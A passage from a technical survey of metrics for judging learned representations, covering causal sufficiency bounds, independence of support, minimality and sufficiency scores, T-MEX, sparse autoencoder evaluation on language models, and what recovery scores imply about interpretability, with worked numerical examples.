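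Even when the bound can be estimated, it can be well below the true PNS. In one of their simulations, the label matches a binary feature, except in a random 20% of cases where it is reversed. The label is positive in 80% of cases with the feature on and in 20% with it off, so the lower bound is 0.6. But turning the feature on makes the label positive in the 80% of cases without a reversal and negative in the others, so the true PNS is 0.8. A second feature was correlated with the first but had no effect on the label, and the conditional bound correctly identified it as spurious.

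Wang and Jordan also trained encoders to maximize the bound. In one test, they randomly added the words "as", "also", "am" and "an" to positive product reviews. Logistic regression ranked these words among the most informative, but their method chose words that were more relevant to the ratings. On another set of Kindle reviews, the accuracy of logistic regression fell from 0.850 on ordinary test data to 0.468 on counterfactual reviews. Their method was much less accurate on the ordinary data, at 0.618, but fell only to 0.572 on the counterfactual reviews. When positivity failed, in photographs in which only men had goatees, the method recognized goatees with an accuracy of 0.728, compared with 0.867 for an ordinary variational autoencoder.

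### Rotation and the independence-of-support score

The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) of a whole representation cannot detect whether its variables have been mixed. An invertible map, such as a rotation, gives each pair of values (z1, z2) a new code, but the same images still share a code, so the PNS of the pair is unchanged for every label. The PNS of single variables may change. For example, suppose a label depends only on z1 and the new code consists of z1 + z2 and z1 − z2. Changing either the sum or the difference alone changes z1, so both appear relevant to the label.

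Wang and Jordan measure disentanglement with a separate score, the *independence-of-support score* (IOSS), where 0 is best. The support of a variable is the set of values it can take. They adopt the definition of Suter and colleagues, under which disentangled features may share a common cause but do not cause one another. If that common cause makes some combinations rarer but none impossible, a scatterplot of two such features fills a rectangle, though not necessarily evenly. In a dataset of animal photographs, "rabbit" and "sea background" violate this condition because they don't occur together.

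To compute IOSS, the evaluator rescales every learned variable to run from 0 to 1 and finds the point in the resulting square (or hypercube) that is farthest from any code that occurs. IOSS is the distance from that point to the nearest code.

Suppose z1 and z2 each range from 0 to 1. In the mixed code, ẑ1 = 2·z1 + z2 reaches its maximum of 3 only if both latent variables are 1, and then ẑ2 is also 3. After rescaling, the codes fill a parallelogram with corners at (0, 0), (2/3, 1/3), (1, 1) and (1/3, 2/3). The corner (1, 0) of the unit square is √2/3 from the parallelogram, so IOSS is 0.47. For a rotation by 45 degrees, the codes fill a diamond and IOSS is 0.35. IOSS detects the mixing in both codes, but it gives the rotation the better score even though the rotation mixes the latent variables more thoroughly.

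IOSS is easy to compute because it does not use the true latent variables, but two independent random numbers between 0 and 1 also get a perfect score of 0. The mixed code gets the same score after the Darmois construction from nonlinear ICA turns its two variables into percentiles, because the percentiles fill the unit square evenly even though the first still mixes z1 and z2.

Wang and Jordan prove that independent supports determine the variables up to order and an invertible change of each, but only under further conditions that this code does not meet. One condition is that each learned variable depends on the same latent variables everywhere. If z1 and z2 are independent and uniform, the second percentile equals z2 when 2·z1 + z2 is between 1 and 2, but depends on both z1 and z2 elsewhere. Wang and Jordan credit several researchers, including von Kügelgen and Besserve, with finding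 a counterexample to an earlier version of the theorem.

IOSS was tested on four image datasets, using images selected so that the true factors had correlations above 0.8. Each test paired the true factors with an entangled version, made by adding a random cubic polynomial of all the factors to each factor. The table gives, for each score, the share of pairs in which the true factors scored better than the entangled version.

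| Score | MPI3D | SmallNORB | dSprites | Cars3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOSS | 0.998 | 0.968 | 0.980 | 0.892 |
| Wasserstein dependency | 0.956 | 0.478 | 0.310 | 0.964 |
| Total correlation | 0.858 | 0.070 | 0.162 | 0.090 |
| IRS (uses the true factors) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Wasserstein dependency and total correlation measure statistical dependence, so they give correctly separated factors a worse score when the factors are correlated. On three of the datasets, total correlation scored the entangled version better in more than 80% of pairs. Among the scores that don't use the true factors, IOSS was the best on every dataset except Cars3D. However, a strong correlation can still raise the IOSS of a correct code in a small sample, because it leaves the corners of the rectangle nearly empty. IOSS values are comparable only when the sample size and the number of learned variables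 are the same.

### Minimality and sufficiency as shares of information

Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, call a learned variable *sufficient* for a latent variable if it contains all the information about it that the image contains. They call it *minimal* if it contains no other information. With I for mutual information and x for the image, the scores are

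minimality: mᵢⱼ = I(ẑⱼ; zᵢ) / I(ẑⱼ; x)

sufficiency: sᵢⱼ = I(ẑⱼ; zᵢ) / I(zᵢ; x)

The overall minimality is the average of each learned variable's highest mᵢⱼ, and the overall sufficiency is the average of each latent variable's highest sᵢⱼ. The best score for both is 1. In practice, the evaluator sorts continuous values into bins. If the encoder is deterministic and the image determines the latent variables, the two denominators are the entropies of ẑⱼ and zᵢ.

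Many older definitions assume that the factors are independent and require that a learned variable ẑ for the shape of a fruit contain no information about its colour. No accurate variable can meet this requirement if most banana-shaped fruits are yellow. Almudévar and Ortega require only that ẑ contain no information about colour beyond what the shape reveals, that is, I(ẑ; colour | shape) = 0. They require the same for *nuisances*, irrelevant features of the image such as shadows.

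A minimal variable meets both requirements, but a variable can meet each requirement separately without being minimal. Suppose colour and shadow are independent coin flips, and a learned variable records the shape and whether the two flips agree. Neither flip alone reveals whether they agree, so the variable carries no extra information about colour or shadow separately, but it still contains information unrelated to shape. Almudévar and Ortega also prove that a variable is sufficient exactly when the other learned variables add no information about the latent variable and the whole representation retains everything the image reveals about that latent variable.

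In the next table, z1 and z2 are fair coin flips with values 0 and 1. They either are independent or agree in 90% of cases.

| Code | Minimality, independent | Minimality, 90% agreement | Sufficiency, independent | Sufficiency, 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z1 and z2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed code | 0.50 | 0.68 | 1 | 1 |
| z1 + z2 and z1 − z2 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| z1 twice | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
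| Random flips unrelated to the data | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the mixed code, ẑ1 = 2·z1 + z2 takes a different value for each of the four combinations of flips, so it is sufficient for both latent variables, but only one of its two bits concerns z1. The code that outputs z1 twice is missing z2, but this shows only in its sufficiency. It is still perfectly minimal because the formula doesn't require different learned variables to match different latent ones.

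Sufficiency for that code rises from 0.50 to 0.77 when the flips become dependent, although the encoder hasn't changed. Almudévar and Ortega want a score to rise with dependence for mixed codes, because a variable that mixes in a correlated factor still carries mostly information about its own factor. But the rise makes a lost variable harder to notice, as it does with MCC.

As with MIG, the scores of continuous variables depend on how the variables are binned. For the mixed code with independent Gaussian latent variables, minimality and sufficiency are at most 0.29 with 16 equally filled bins. Both fall towards 0 with finer bins, while the unmixed code keeps a score of 1. Bins that are too coarse can hide extra information, such as the narrow intervals in the impure code of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues.

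Almudévar and Ortega first tested the scores on constructed codes with four factors of five values each, varying the dependence between the factors and the mixing in the code. Minimality and sufficiency were the only scores that equalled 1 for unmixed codes at every level of dependence and also rose with dependence for mixed codes. MIG and DCI disentanglement were below 1 even for the unmixed code with independent factors. Both should equal 1 in that case with unlimited data, so the shortfall comes from how the study estimated them. In another test, adding nuisance information to each learned variable without hiding the factor's value lowered minimality but did not change sufficiency or the older scores.

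They then trained 36 encoders on each of three image datasets and made the factors dependent only in the evaluation data. Sufficiency best predicted how accurately a classifier could infer a factor from a single learned variable after training on 1,000 examples. Its correlation with accuracy stayed stable as dependence increased, while the other scores' correlations fell sharply. Minimality correlated strongly with IRS at every level of dependence, but most other scores correlated weakly or negatively with minimality.

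Both tests measure nearly the same properties as the scores. Accuracy from a single learned variable is nearly what sufficiency measures, and IRS, like minimality, is high if a learned variable responds to only one factor. The experiments are good evidence that the scores still measure sufficiency and minimality when factors are dependent, but weak evidence that the scores predict success at other tasks. Almudévar and Ortega acknowledge that binning works poorly for groups of variables, because the number of bins grows exponentially with the size of the group.

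### T-MEX

Yao and colleagues designed T-MEX (test-based measurement exclusivity) to check a specific claim about which learned variable depends on which latent variables. The evaluator proceeds as follows:

1. Write the claim as a table, with a 1 where a learned variable should depend on a latent variable and a 0 elsewhere.
2. For every pair, test whether the learned variable is independent of the latent variable once all the other latent variables are known.
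3. Make a second table, with a 1 wherever the test rejects independence.
4. Count the entries in which the two tables differ.

Suppose the claim is that ẑ1 depends only on z1 and ẑ2 only on z2. For the mixed code, all four tests detect a dependence. Two of these dependences contradict the claim, so T-MEX is 2. Given enough data, this holds at any correlation strictly between −1 and 1. If the claim is only that the code recovers the latent variables up to an invertible linear map, each learned variable may depend on both latent variables, and T-MEX is 0.

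T-MEX needs the true latent values and the learned values for the same cases. Yao and colleagues state that observational data are enough, so no interventions are required. Even a biased selection of cases is acceptable if it leaves the conditional independence between learned and latent variables unchanged. One of their experiments uses data from a randomized trial, but the trial serves only to estimate a treatment effect.

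T-MEX counts missing and unwanted dependencies equally. All four faulty codes in the coin-flip table score 2, including the one unrelated to the data, so the evaluator should also publish the table of test results. A perfect code in the wrong order scores 4, so the evaluator has to match the learned variables to the true ones before computing the score.

Chance adds errors too. If each test wrongly rejects independence with probability at most α and detects a real dependence with probability at least β, the expected T-MEX of a correct encoder is at most

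α · (number of zeros in the claim) + (1 − β) · (number of ones)

With ten latent variables matched one to one, α = 0.05 and β = 0.95, the expected T-MEX of a perfect encoder is 90 · 0.05 + 10 · 0.05 = 5, so a score of 5 would be unremarkable. When all the tests share one sample, Yao and colleagues recommend a correction for multiple testing, which reduces false alarms but makes weak dependencies harder to detect. They also note that for continuous variables, no valid test of conditional independence can detect every kind of dependence, so a T-MEX of 0 may mean that the chosen test missed a dependence.

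The method fails if the latent variables determine one another exactly. In the electric circuit, the resistance determines the temperature, so anyone who knows the other latent variables already knows the temperature. The same is true of the other three quantities. A perfect encoder of all four therefore shows none of its four expected dependencies and gets a T-MEX of about 4, the same as a useless encoder.

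In the simulation with the correct and the deliberately spoiled encoders, Yao and colleagues also tested an encoder trained for only 51 steps. Its average T-MEX was 1.18, between those of the other two. They used each encoder's output to adjust for z1, which influenced both a treatment and its outcome. The bias of the estimated treatment effect closely followed T-MEX but not R².

Yao and colleagues' other experiment used videos of ants in groups of three, recorded in a trial of how exposure to a pathogen affects grooming. They trained 2,400 classifiers to recognize grooming. The predicted label should depend on whether the ants are grooming, but not on the treatment once the true label is known. Among classifiers with more than 80% accuracy, those that failed this test gave significantly more biased estimates of the treatment effect (p = 0.0047).

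Suppose untreated ants groom in 20% of frames and treated ants in 30%, an effect of 10 percentage points. A classifier without false alarms that detects 90% of grooming in untreated ants but only 70% in treated ones would report 18% and 21%, an effect of 3 points, even though it is 98% accurate on untreated ants and 91% accurate on treated ones. T-MEX can detect the unequal detection rates. But a classifier that detects 80% of grooming in both groups passes the test and still reports 16% and 24%, an effect of only 8 points.

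### Copies, contrasts and low values

Suppose ẑ1 and ẑ2 are both copies of a coin flip z, and the model answers "yes" if at least one of them is 1. Setting ẑ1 to 1 always produces a "yes", so its PS is 1. Setting it to 0 never turns a "yes" into a "no", because ẑ2 is still 1, so its PN is 0. The same holds for ẑ2, so each copy is sufficient but not necessary. The PNS of each is 0.5, but overwriting both together gives a PNS of 1, as does changing z in the image.

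If the model instead answers "yes" only when both copies are 1, each copy is necessary and neither is sufficient, but each still has a PNS of 0.5. PN and PS distinguish these two models, so an evaluator who can compute them should report them too. Almudévar and Ortega's scores are 1 for both copies in either model because they don't depend on how the model uses the learned variables.

In 2024, Makelov and colleagues tested whether the features of sparse autoencoders are sufficient and necessary for a language task. To test sufficiency, they replaced hidden states with the autoencoder's reconstructions and checked whether the model could still do the task. To test necessity, they removed the reconstructed part and checked whether performance fell. If another part of the model holds a copy of the information, performance may not fall even though the model normally uses the features. Both tests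 concern the features as a group, whereas later work, such as the steering experiments by Mueller and colleagues, examined single features and their side effects.

PNS also depends on the outcome and on the value the cause is compared with. A feature for a dog's face may have a PNS near 1 for the label "dog" and near 0 for "indoors". If a feature can be low, medium or high, and the outcome occurs in 20%, 80% and 90% of those cases, the lower bound on PNS is 0.7 for high against low but only 0.1 for high against medium. Wang and Jordan compare a value with all the others, weighted by how common they are. If low and medium are equally common, the lower bound for high is 0.4. If medium is nine times as common as low, the bound is 0.16, although the feature's effect is the same.

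A PNS near 0 means that, for this contrast, the variable determines this outcome in at most a few cases. The variable may still match a latent variable exactly, because the model may ignore it or use it for another output. A lower bound near 0 rules out even less, because the true PNS can be much higher. For example, if a cause produces an outcome in half of all cases and prevents it in the other half, the outcome is equally common with and without the cause. The bounds are then 0 and 0.5, and the true PNS is 0.5.

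Low sufficiency means that no single learned variable contains most of the information about a latent variable, at the chosen bin width. Several together may still contain it. For example, an encoder could represent a coin flip with two random bits that match only when the coin lands heads. Neither bit alone gives any information about the flip, so sufficiency is 0, but the two together determine it.

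If minimality is low, the learned variables do not, on average, carry information mainly about one labelled latent variable each. The score does not show what else they carry information about. For example, minimality is 0.5 for the mixed code, but it is also 0.5 if every learned variable records one coin flip and whether a randomly chosen background is light or dark. Reporting the mutual information between each learned variable and each latent variable distinguishes these two codes, because ẑ1 shares one bit with z2 in the mixed code and none in the code that records the background.

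## Scoring a model whose true latent variables are unknown

Nobody knows which true latent variables a pretrained language model tracks or how many there are. An evaluator therefore can't compute an MCC or DCI score as defined and has to use a substitute.

Most of these substitutes concern sparse autoencoders. The idea behind them is that a model can store more features than its hidden state has dimensions if each feature has its own direction and only a few are active at a time. A hidden state x would then be a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by a strength. The encoder of a sparse autoencoder estimates the strengths z1, …, zm, most of them zero, and the decoder adds up the corresponding directions (plus a constant, omitted here):

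x̂ = z1·d1 + z2·d2 + … + zm·dm

Training minimizes the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² while keeping z sparse, either by penalizing the strengths or by setting a fixed limit on how many can be nonzero. A TopK autoencoder, for example, keeps only the k largest strengths. Researchers hope that the directions d1, …, dm match those the model uses.

These autoencoders are difficult to score because of their size. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses autoencoders with 73,728 features for hidden states of 2,304 numbers. The larger of two concept tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) uses 113 labelled datasets. Even if each dataset corresponded to a different one of the 73,728 features, more than 99.8% of the features would have no label. Rare features are also hard to label. If a feature is active twice per million words,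 an annotator who reads 100,000 words at random will probably not see it.

### Agreement between training runs

An evaluator can train the same model twice from different random starting weights and compare the learned representations with each other instead of with the true latent variables. Khemakhem and colleagues did this in 2020 with 20 runs on each of several image datasets. They fitted the matching between runs on half of the test images and computed the MCC on the other half. Their model, which has an identifiability guarantee, gave more consistent representations than a similar model without one.

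Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a version for sparse autoencoders that compares directions instead of activations. If two runs have directions a1, …, am and a′1, …, a′m, then

agreement = max over π of (1/m) · Σᵢ |aᵢ · a′_π(i)| / (‖aᵢ‖ · ‖a′_π(i)‖)

where π runs over all one-to-one pairings. Each term is an absolute cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

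For TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features, trained on the small language model Pythia-160M, agreement was 0.80. Random directions would score about 0.15 at this size, so chance explains little of it. Song and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement, so 0.80 is closer to a best case than a typical value. Agreement also varied widely between features. The 33 most frequently active features had an average similarity of 0.96 between runs, compared with 0.51 for the 127 rarest.

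Chanin cites a lower figure from Paulo and Belrose, who found that runs share only about 30% of their features. That figure is a share of features, while the other is an average similarity. According to Song and colleagues, the lower figure also comes from standard autoencoders, which have no fixed limit on active features.

To test whether agreement between runs indicates recovery, Song and colleagues generated data from known directions. With 16 true features in eight dimensions, the TopK autoencoder recovered the directions with an average similarity of 0.97, and agreement between runs was about as high. The standard autoencoder reached 0.63, only slightly above the roughly 0.6 that random directions would score in so few dimensions.

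When the autoencoder had 160 features for 80 true ones, recovery was 0.95 but agreement was only 0.77. Song and colleagues explain that several learned directions can then match the same true feature about equally well, so different runs learn different ones. Recovery also averages over only the 80 matched features, while agreement averages over all 160. With 80 learned features for 800 true ones, recovery was 0.75 and agreement 0.60.

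They treat agreement as a practical lower bound on recovery because it was never much higher than recovery in these tests, but this bound doesn't hold in general. Two runs that both end in the mixed code agree perfectly, although neither recovers the true variables. This can realistically happen with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance. If z1 and z2 have equal variance and are positively correlated, it returns the directions of z1 + z2 and z1 − z2 every time. Agreement is then 1, but each direction has a similarity of only 0.71 with the true ones.

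Sparse autoencoders may have a shared bias of this kind. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) points out that an autoencoder with fewer features than the model can lower its error by blending features that tend to occur together. Since every run minimizes the same error, training favors this blending in all of them.

Song and colleagues also cite a theorem under which agreeing runs would have to be correct. Suppose that every hidden state combines at most k features, and that no two such combinations give the same hidden state. Then, with suitable data, any autoencoder that meets the same conditions and reconstructs the data perfectly has the true directions, up to order and scale. But the theorem uses k·C(m, k)² samples, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from m. For k = 3 and m = 16,384, that is about 10²⁴ samples, far more than the 500 million tokens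 (words or parts of words) used to train the autoencoders on Pythia-160M. Real autoencoders also don't reconstruct perfectly, so the theorem doesn't make the 0.80 evidence of recovery.

### Synthetic data with planted features

Researchers can score against known latent variables by building artificial hidden states from directions they have chosen. Korznikov and colleagues built such states from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder the correct number of features and the correct sparsity.

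When all planted features were equally common, three of four types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. In one of the three, BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 planted features had a learned direction with a similarity above 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features. When some features were much more common than others, as is likely in language, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

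A model can reconstruct hidden states well without recovering the planted directions, because 3,200 directions are a lot for a 100-dimensional space. Among 3,200 random directions, the one closest to a given hidden state typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it, enough to account for about 12% of the state's squared length. Repeating this step 20 times, each time on what remains, accounts for roughly 90%, even though the directions used are unrelated to the planted ones.

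Chanin and Garriga-Alonso observed this effect in trained autoencoders. Their benchmark has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Many features form trees, in which a specific feature (such as "golden retriever") can be active only if a general one ("dog") is. Some features are much more common than others, and the features are weakly correlated. The autoencoders have only 4,096 features, because autoencoders for language models are probably also too small to represent every feature.

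Matching pursuit autoencoders, which choose features one after another as in the calculation above, explained the most variance but had poor recovery. When the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, which crowds the features further, these autoencoders explained more variance but their recovery worsened. Matryoshka autoencoders, in which the first features on the list must also reconstruct the hidden state without the rest, had the best recovery despite poor reconstruction.

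They also tested whether each learned feature is active at the right times, using the F1 score. It combines precision (how often the planted feature is active when the learned one is) with recall (how often the learned feature is active when the planted one is). For example, a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.86 give an F1 of 0.88. The best autoencoder's average F1 was about the same. Logistic regressions trained with the true labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the hidden states contained information that the autoencoders missed.

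The benchmark's MCC, like ordinary MCC, ignores dropped variables, so an autoencoder that contains exactly the 4,096 most common directions scores 1 even though it misses three quarters of the features.

Tests with planted features also don't show conclusively which architecture is best. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four architectures on the same benchmark, Matryoshka came last. With a target of 20 active features, its average similarity to the planted directions was 0.31, compared with 0.64 for TopK. They used their own training settings and a different recovery score, and either difference could explain why the ranking reversed.

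Sparsity accounts for some of the disagreement about whether recovery is possible. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds that sparse autoencoders generally fail to recover all features unless the true features are extremely sparse. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025), an algorithm called GBA recovered nearly all of 4,096 planted features, but only three (0.07%) were active in each sample, compared with 0.6% in the experiments by Korznikov and colleagues. The method matters too, since TopK succeeded with 0.6% of features active when the features were equally common.

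### A partial list of labelled concepts

Alternatively, an evaluator can score only the concepts that have labels. In *sparse probing*, the evaluator compares texts with and without a concept, such as French and non-French texts, and finds the k features whose average activation differs most between the two groups. A logistic regression then predicts the concept from these features alone. High accuracy with k = 1 means a single feature follows the concept closely.

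Choosing the best of thousands of features inflates the score unless the evaluator tests the chosen feature on new data. Suppose 73,728 features are coin flips unrelated to the concept, and there are 100 labelled texts. A typical feature matches the label on about 50 texts, but the best one matches either the label or its opposite on about 72. Its accuracy on new texts is 50%. With 1,000 labelled texts, the best feature still reaches about 57% by luck. The evaluator therefore has to set the test texts aside before choosing the feature. If the evaluator chooses it using all 100 texts and then fits the regression on 80, accuracy on the other 20 will still be about 72%.

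Chanin used the planted features of SynthSAEBench to check whether sparse probing tracks recovery. Across 35 autoencoders, the rank correlation between probing accuracy and MCC ranged from 0.48 to 0.87, depending on the type of concept and the number of autoencoder features each probe used. The correlation was weak or negative for planted features so rare that the autoencoders weren't expected to learn them. Sparse probing is therefore a useful guide to recovery, but it stops distinguishing between autoencoders once accuracy nears its maximum. With 16 features per probe, nearly all of the autoencoders exceeded 99% accuracy on single planted features, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

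Two other common tests did worse. Spurious correlation removal trains a deliberately biased classifier and measures how much of the bias disappears when the evaluator deletes the features linked to it. At its usual setting, it ranked an artificial autoencoder with perfect features below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Targeted probe perturbation measures whether deleting features harms only the intended classifier. At its usual setting, its scores had a correlation of −0.03 with MCC. Chanin advises against using either test.

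Some published differences are also too small to trust. When Chanin repeated the same probing test on one autoencoder with different random seeds, scores from two single runs at k = 1 had to differ by at least 0.035 to be reliably different. A version of the test with 113 datasets instead of five lowered this threshold to 0.004.

### Trained and frozen autoencoders

Testing on held-out data doesn't remove every advantage of having more directions to choose from. A random direction in a language model's hidden state may happen to correlate with French, and the correlation will persist in new texts because the model does encode French. Among tens of thousands of random directions, some will correlate fairly well with almost any common concept. To measure this effect, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values. The table shows averages over three runs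 for BatchTopK autoencoders with about 160 active features, using layer 12 of the language model Gemma-2-2B.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

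(Causal editing is the average of effect and isolation in the Ravel benchmark.)

They also scored how well a language model can describe each feature. A second language model uses the description to predict which texts activate the feature, and its accuracy is the score. The fully trained version scored 0.90, and the version whose decoder stayed near its random initialization scored 0.88.

Korznikov and colleagues overstate these results when they conclude that the baselines match fully trained autoencoders, because they compare full training with whichever baseline does best on each score. The frozen decoder comes close on probing but is much worse at editing, and the decoder kept near its start does the reverse. In their own significance tests, full training was better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one feature and 20 of 30 for editing.

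The baselines are also only partly random. Probing uses the encoder's outputs, and the frozen-decoder baseline has a trained encoder, so the frozen-encoder baseline is the fairer test of random features. Its probing accuracy is 0.64, compared with 0.72 for trained features and 0.50 for guessing. Random features thus achieve over 60% of the trained features' advantage over guessing. A probing accuracy of 0.64 is no evidence that training found anything, but the trained features do contain something more.

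The editing scores are weaker evidence than the number of comparisons suggests. An intervention that does nothing scores about 0.5. On layer 19 of the same model, the fully trained BatchTopK autoencoder scored 0.51 and the baselines scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the near-tie shows only that none of them could edit the model.

The most surprising baseline is the decoder whose directions are kept near their random starting directions, which scores as well on editing as the fully trained one. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its start, but this still allows a direction of length 1 to have a learned component of up to 0.6. Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduces the learned component to at most about 0.31. The editing score then fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the score for probing with one feature from 0.66 to 0.64, so these scores do seem to require little learning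 in the decoder.

Agreement between runs could reveal what these scores miss. If two runs keep their directions this close to different random starts, their agreement can reach only about 0.5, even if every pair of directions moves as far as allowed towards the same target. Song and colleagues measured 0.80 on Pythia-160M, well above this limit, so their TopK features can't have stayed this close to their starting points. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that features often do stay close, because most directions in one of their autoencoders had barely moved after 5% of training. An evaluator can check whether features have stayed close by reporting agreement alongside the frozen baselines.

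One objection to the frozen baselines is that features may be meaningful in groups even if individual features are not. Korznikov and colleagues reply that the best baselines were only 3% to 8% worse when the probe used five features. But on layer 12, the gap for BatchTopK grew from 4% with one feature to 6% with five, which gives the objection some support.

In a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues, sparse autoencoders trained on language models with random weights still found features. Features that appear in both the trained and the random model may come from regularities in the text, and aren't evidence of anything the model has learned.

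### From planted features to real ones

Counterexamples apply to real models without further assumptions. An autoencoder can explain 71% of the variance while recovering 7% of the planted features, so explained variance alone can't establish recovery in any model. Agreement alone can't establish it either, as the principal component example shows.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower bound on difficulty, because the planted features are exactly the kind that sparse autoencoders assume. They argue that an architecture that fails on the benchmark is unlikely to work on a real model. This is plausible but not certain, since real features could be sparser or less crowded than the planted ones. They acknowledge that they don't know how many features a language model has, how strongly these are correlated, or whether all of them are single directions.

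The percentages and rankings apply to a real model only if its features are built like the planted ones. TopK's recovery rate fell from 99.9% to 43% when only the frequencies of the features changed. Chanin found that the correlation between spurious correlation removal and MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across reasonable variants of the same synthetic data. A score that tracks recovery on one artificial dataset may therefore not track it on another, and nobody knows which of these datasets a language model resembles.

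The main evidence that SynthSAEBench's synthetic data resembles real language models is that it reproduces several of their patterns. For example, Matryoshka autoencoders do well on concept tests despite poor reconstruction, and supervised probes beat all the autoencoders. But the evidence for the first pattern comes from SAEBench, a suite of tests that Chanin then evaluated using the synthetic data, finding two of the tests unreliable. The second pattern is more independent evidence because measuring it requires only labelled concepts and held-out accuracy, though many other kinds of synthetic data might reproduce it too.

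## Judging what a score says about interpretability

Researchers often present a high recovery score as evidence that people can understand a representation. The reasoning is that if the learned variables match the factors that generated the data, anyone who knows the factors can read the variables. That inference needs three further premises:

1. People have names for the factors.
2. Each learned variable changes with its factor in a way that people can follow.
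3. The rest of the model uses the variables as their names suggest.

MCC, R² and DCI only compare learned variables with true ones. They don't measure whether the true variables mean anything to people, or what the model does with the learned ones. These limits are easy to overlook when the true variables are a ball's position and brightness, because everyone has words for both.

### Whose concepts?

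In *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso separate the factors that generate an image from the concepts a particular person uses to describe it. Biological processes in an apple tree make an apple look ripe, but most people couldn't name them and would just call the apple red. An encoder that recovered these processes perfectly might make sense to a plant physiologist but be useless to a shopper. Familiar factors can be uninterpretable too, since a colour-blind person may not see a change in hue that a learned variable tracks exactly.

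Concept labels don't remove this difficulty. Marconato and colleagues warn that labels supplied by crowd workers or language models may not match what a given user means by the same word.

Fokkema and colleagues acknowledge that they assume human concepts coincide with the causal variables, which limits where their method applies. They suggest extending it to concepts that are abstractions, or coarser descriptions, of those variables. In the light tunnel, for example, the lamp has red, green and blue LEDs with levels r, g and b, but a person might prefer to describe the light by its brightness, how red or green it is, and how blue or yellow it is. A code that outputs these as r + g + b, r − g and b − (r + g)/2 has an MCC of only 0.70 if the LED levels are independent with equal variance, while a code that copies the levels gets 1. Someone who thinks in terms of brightness may still find the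 first code easier to read.

Fokkema and colleagues' method can already match a concept to a group of causal variables, but the matching is one-to-one, so two concepts can't share the same group. The method therefore doesn't help here, because brightness and the blue-yellow contrast both depend on all three LEDs.

### Changes that people can follow

Suppose the factors do have names. Marconato and colleagues imagine a person with a set of knobs, each of which changes one factor in the image. The person turns the hue knob, sees which learned variable responds, and calls that variable "hue". They call a representation *aligned* if it meets two conditions that make this transfer of names possible:

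- Each learned variable depends on only one factor, apart from independent noise, and every nameable factor has at least one learned variable.
- As the factor increases, the average value of its learned variable always rises or always falls.

A code can be aligned even if it stores a latent variable twice, such as temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. But the code that outputs z1 twice has an IRS of 1 and is not aligned with z1 and z2, because it has no variable for z2.

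Dependence on a single factor is provably equivalent to disentanglement as the interventional robustness score (IRS) measures it. Disentanglement alone doesn't guarantee alignment, because a learned variable that depends on only one factor could still scramble that factor's values.

For example, suppose hue runs evenly from 0 to 1, and an encoder splits that range into ten equal bands, numbered 0 to 9, and rearranges them in the order 5, 2, 7, 0, 9, 6, 3, 8, 1, 4. The code keeps every detail of the hue and nothing else, so its IRS is 1, and a regression with decision trees recovers the hue almost perfectly. But a person who moves a slider along this variable would see the colour jump nine times, from light blue to yellow-green to violet to red and so on. Knowing that the variable encodes hue wouldn't tell them whether the colour at 0.4 on the slider is closer to the colour at 0.3 or at 0.6.

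MCC does detect this problem. The correlation between the scrambled variable and hue is −0.02, by either Pearson or Spearman. If there is one learned variable per factor, a Spearman MCC of exactly 1 shows that both conditions hold on the data tested, because each learned variable then always rises or always falls as its own factor increases. A value slightly below 1 guarantees much less, especially when the factors are correlated.

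Some identifiability theorems also rule out scrambling. If a factor takes values along a line, a continuous invertible change of it must always increase or always decrease, so recovery up to a smooth invertible change of each factor implies alignment with the factors. Hue is an exception because it is circular. An encoder that gives every hue its own place on a single scale must jump somewhere, for instance between two nearly identical reds.

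A learned variable ẑ that always rises with the true variable z can still be hard to interpret. If ẑ = z⁵⁰ and z runs from 0 to 1, then ẑ rises from 0 to just 0.005 over the first 90% of the range, and a person would see it as constant there. Marconato and colleagues allow stricter versions of the condition for applications that need them.

They note that alignment can be measured with a DCI score from a linear regression. A high score is enough to establish both conditions, but the score penalizes nonlinear changes, even harmless ones. They prefer to test the conditions separately, for example by using IRS to test for dependence on one factor. To test the direction of change, they suggest a rank correlation between distances. If two values of a factor are further apart, the corresponding learned values should be too. This test also penalizes harmless nonlinear changes. If ẑ = 2ᶻ, the values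 1, 3 and 4 become 2, 8 and 16. The gap between the first two values is larger than the gap between the last two before the change (2 versus 1) but smaller after it (6 versus 8). An ordinary Spearman correlation between the factor and the learned variable avoids this problem.

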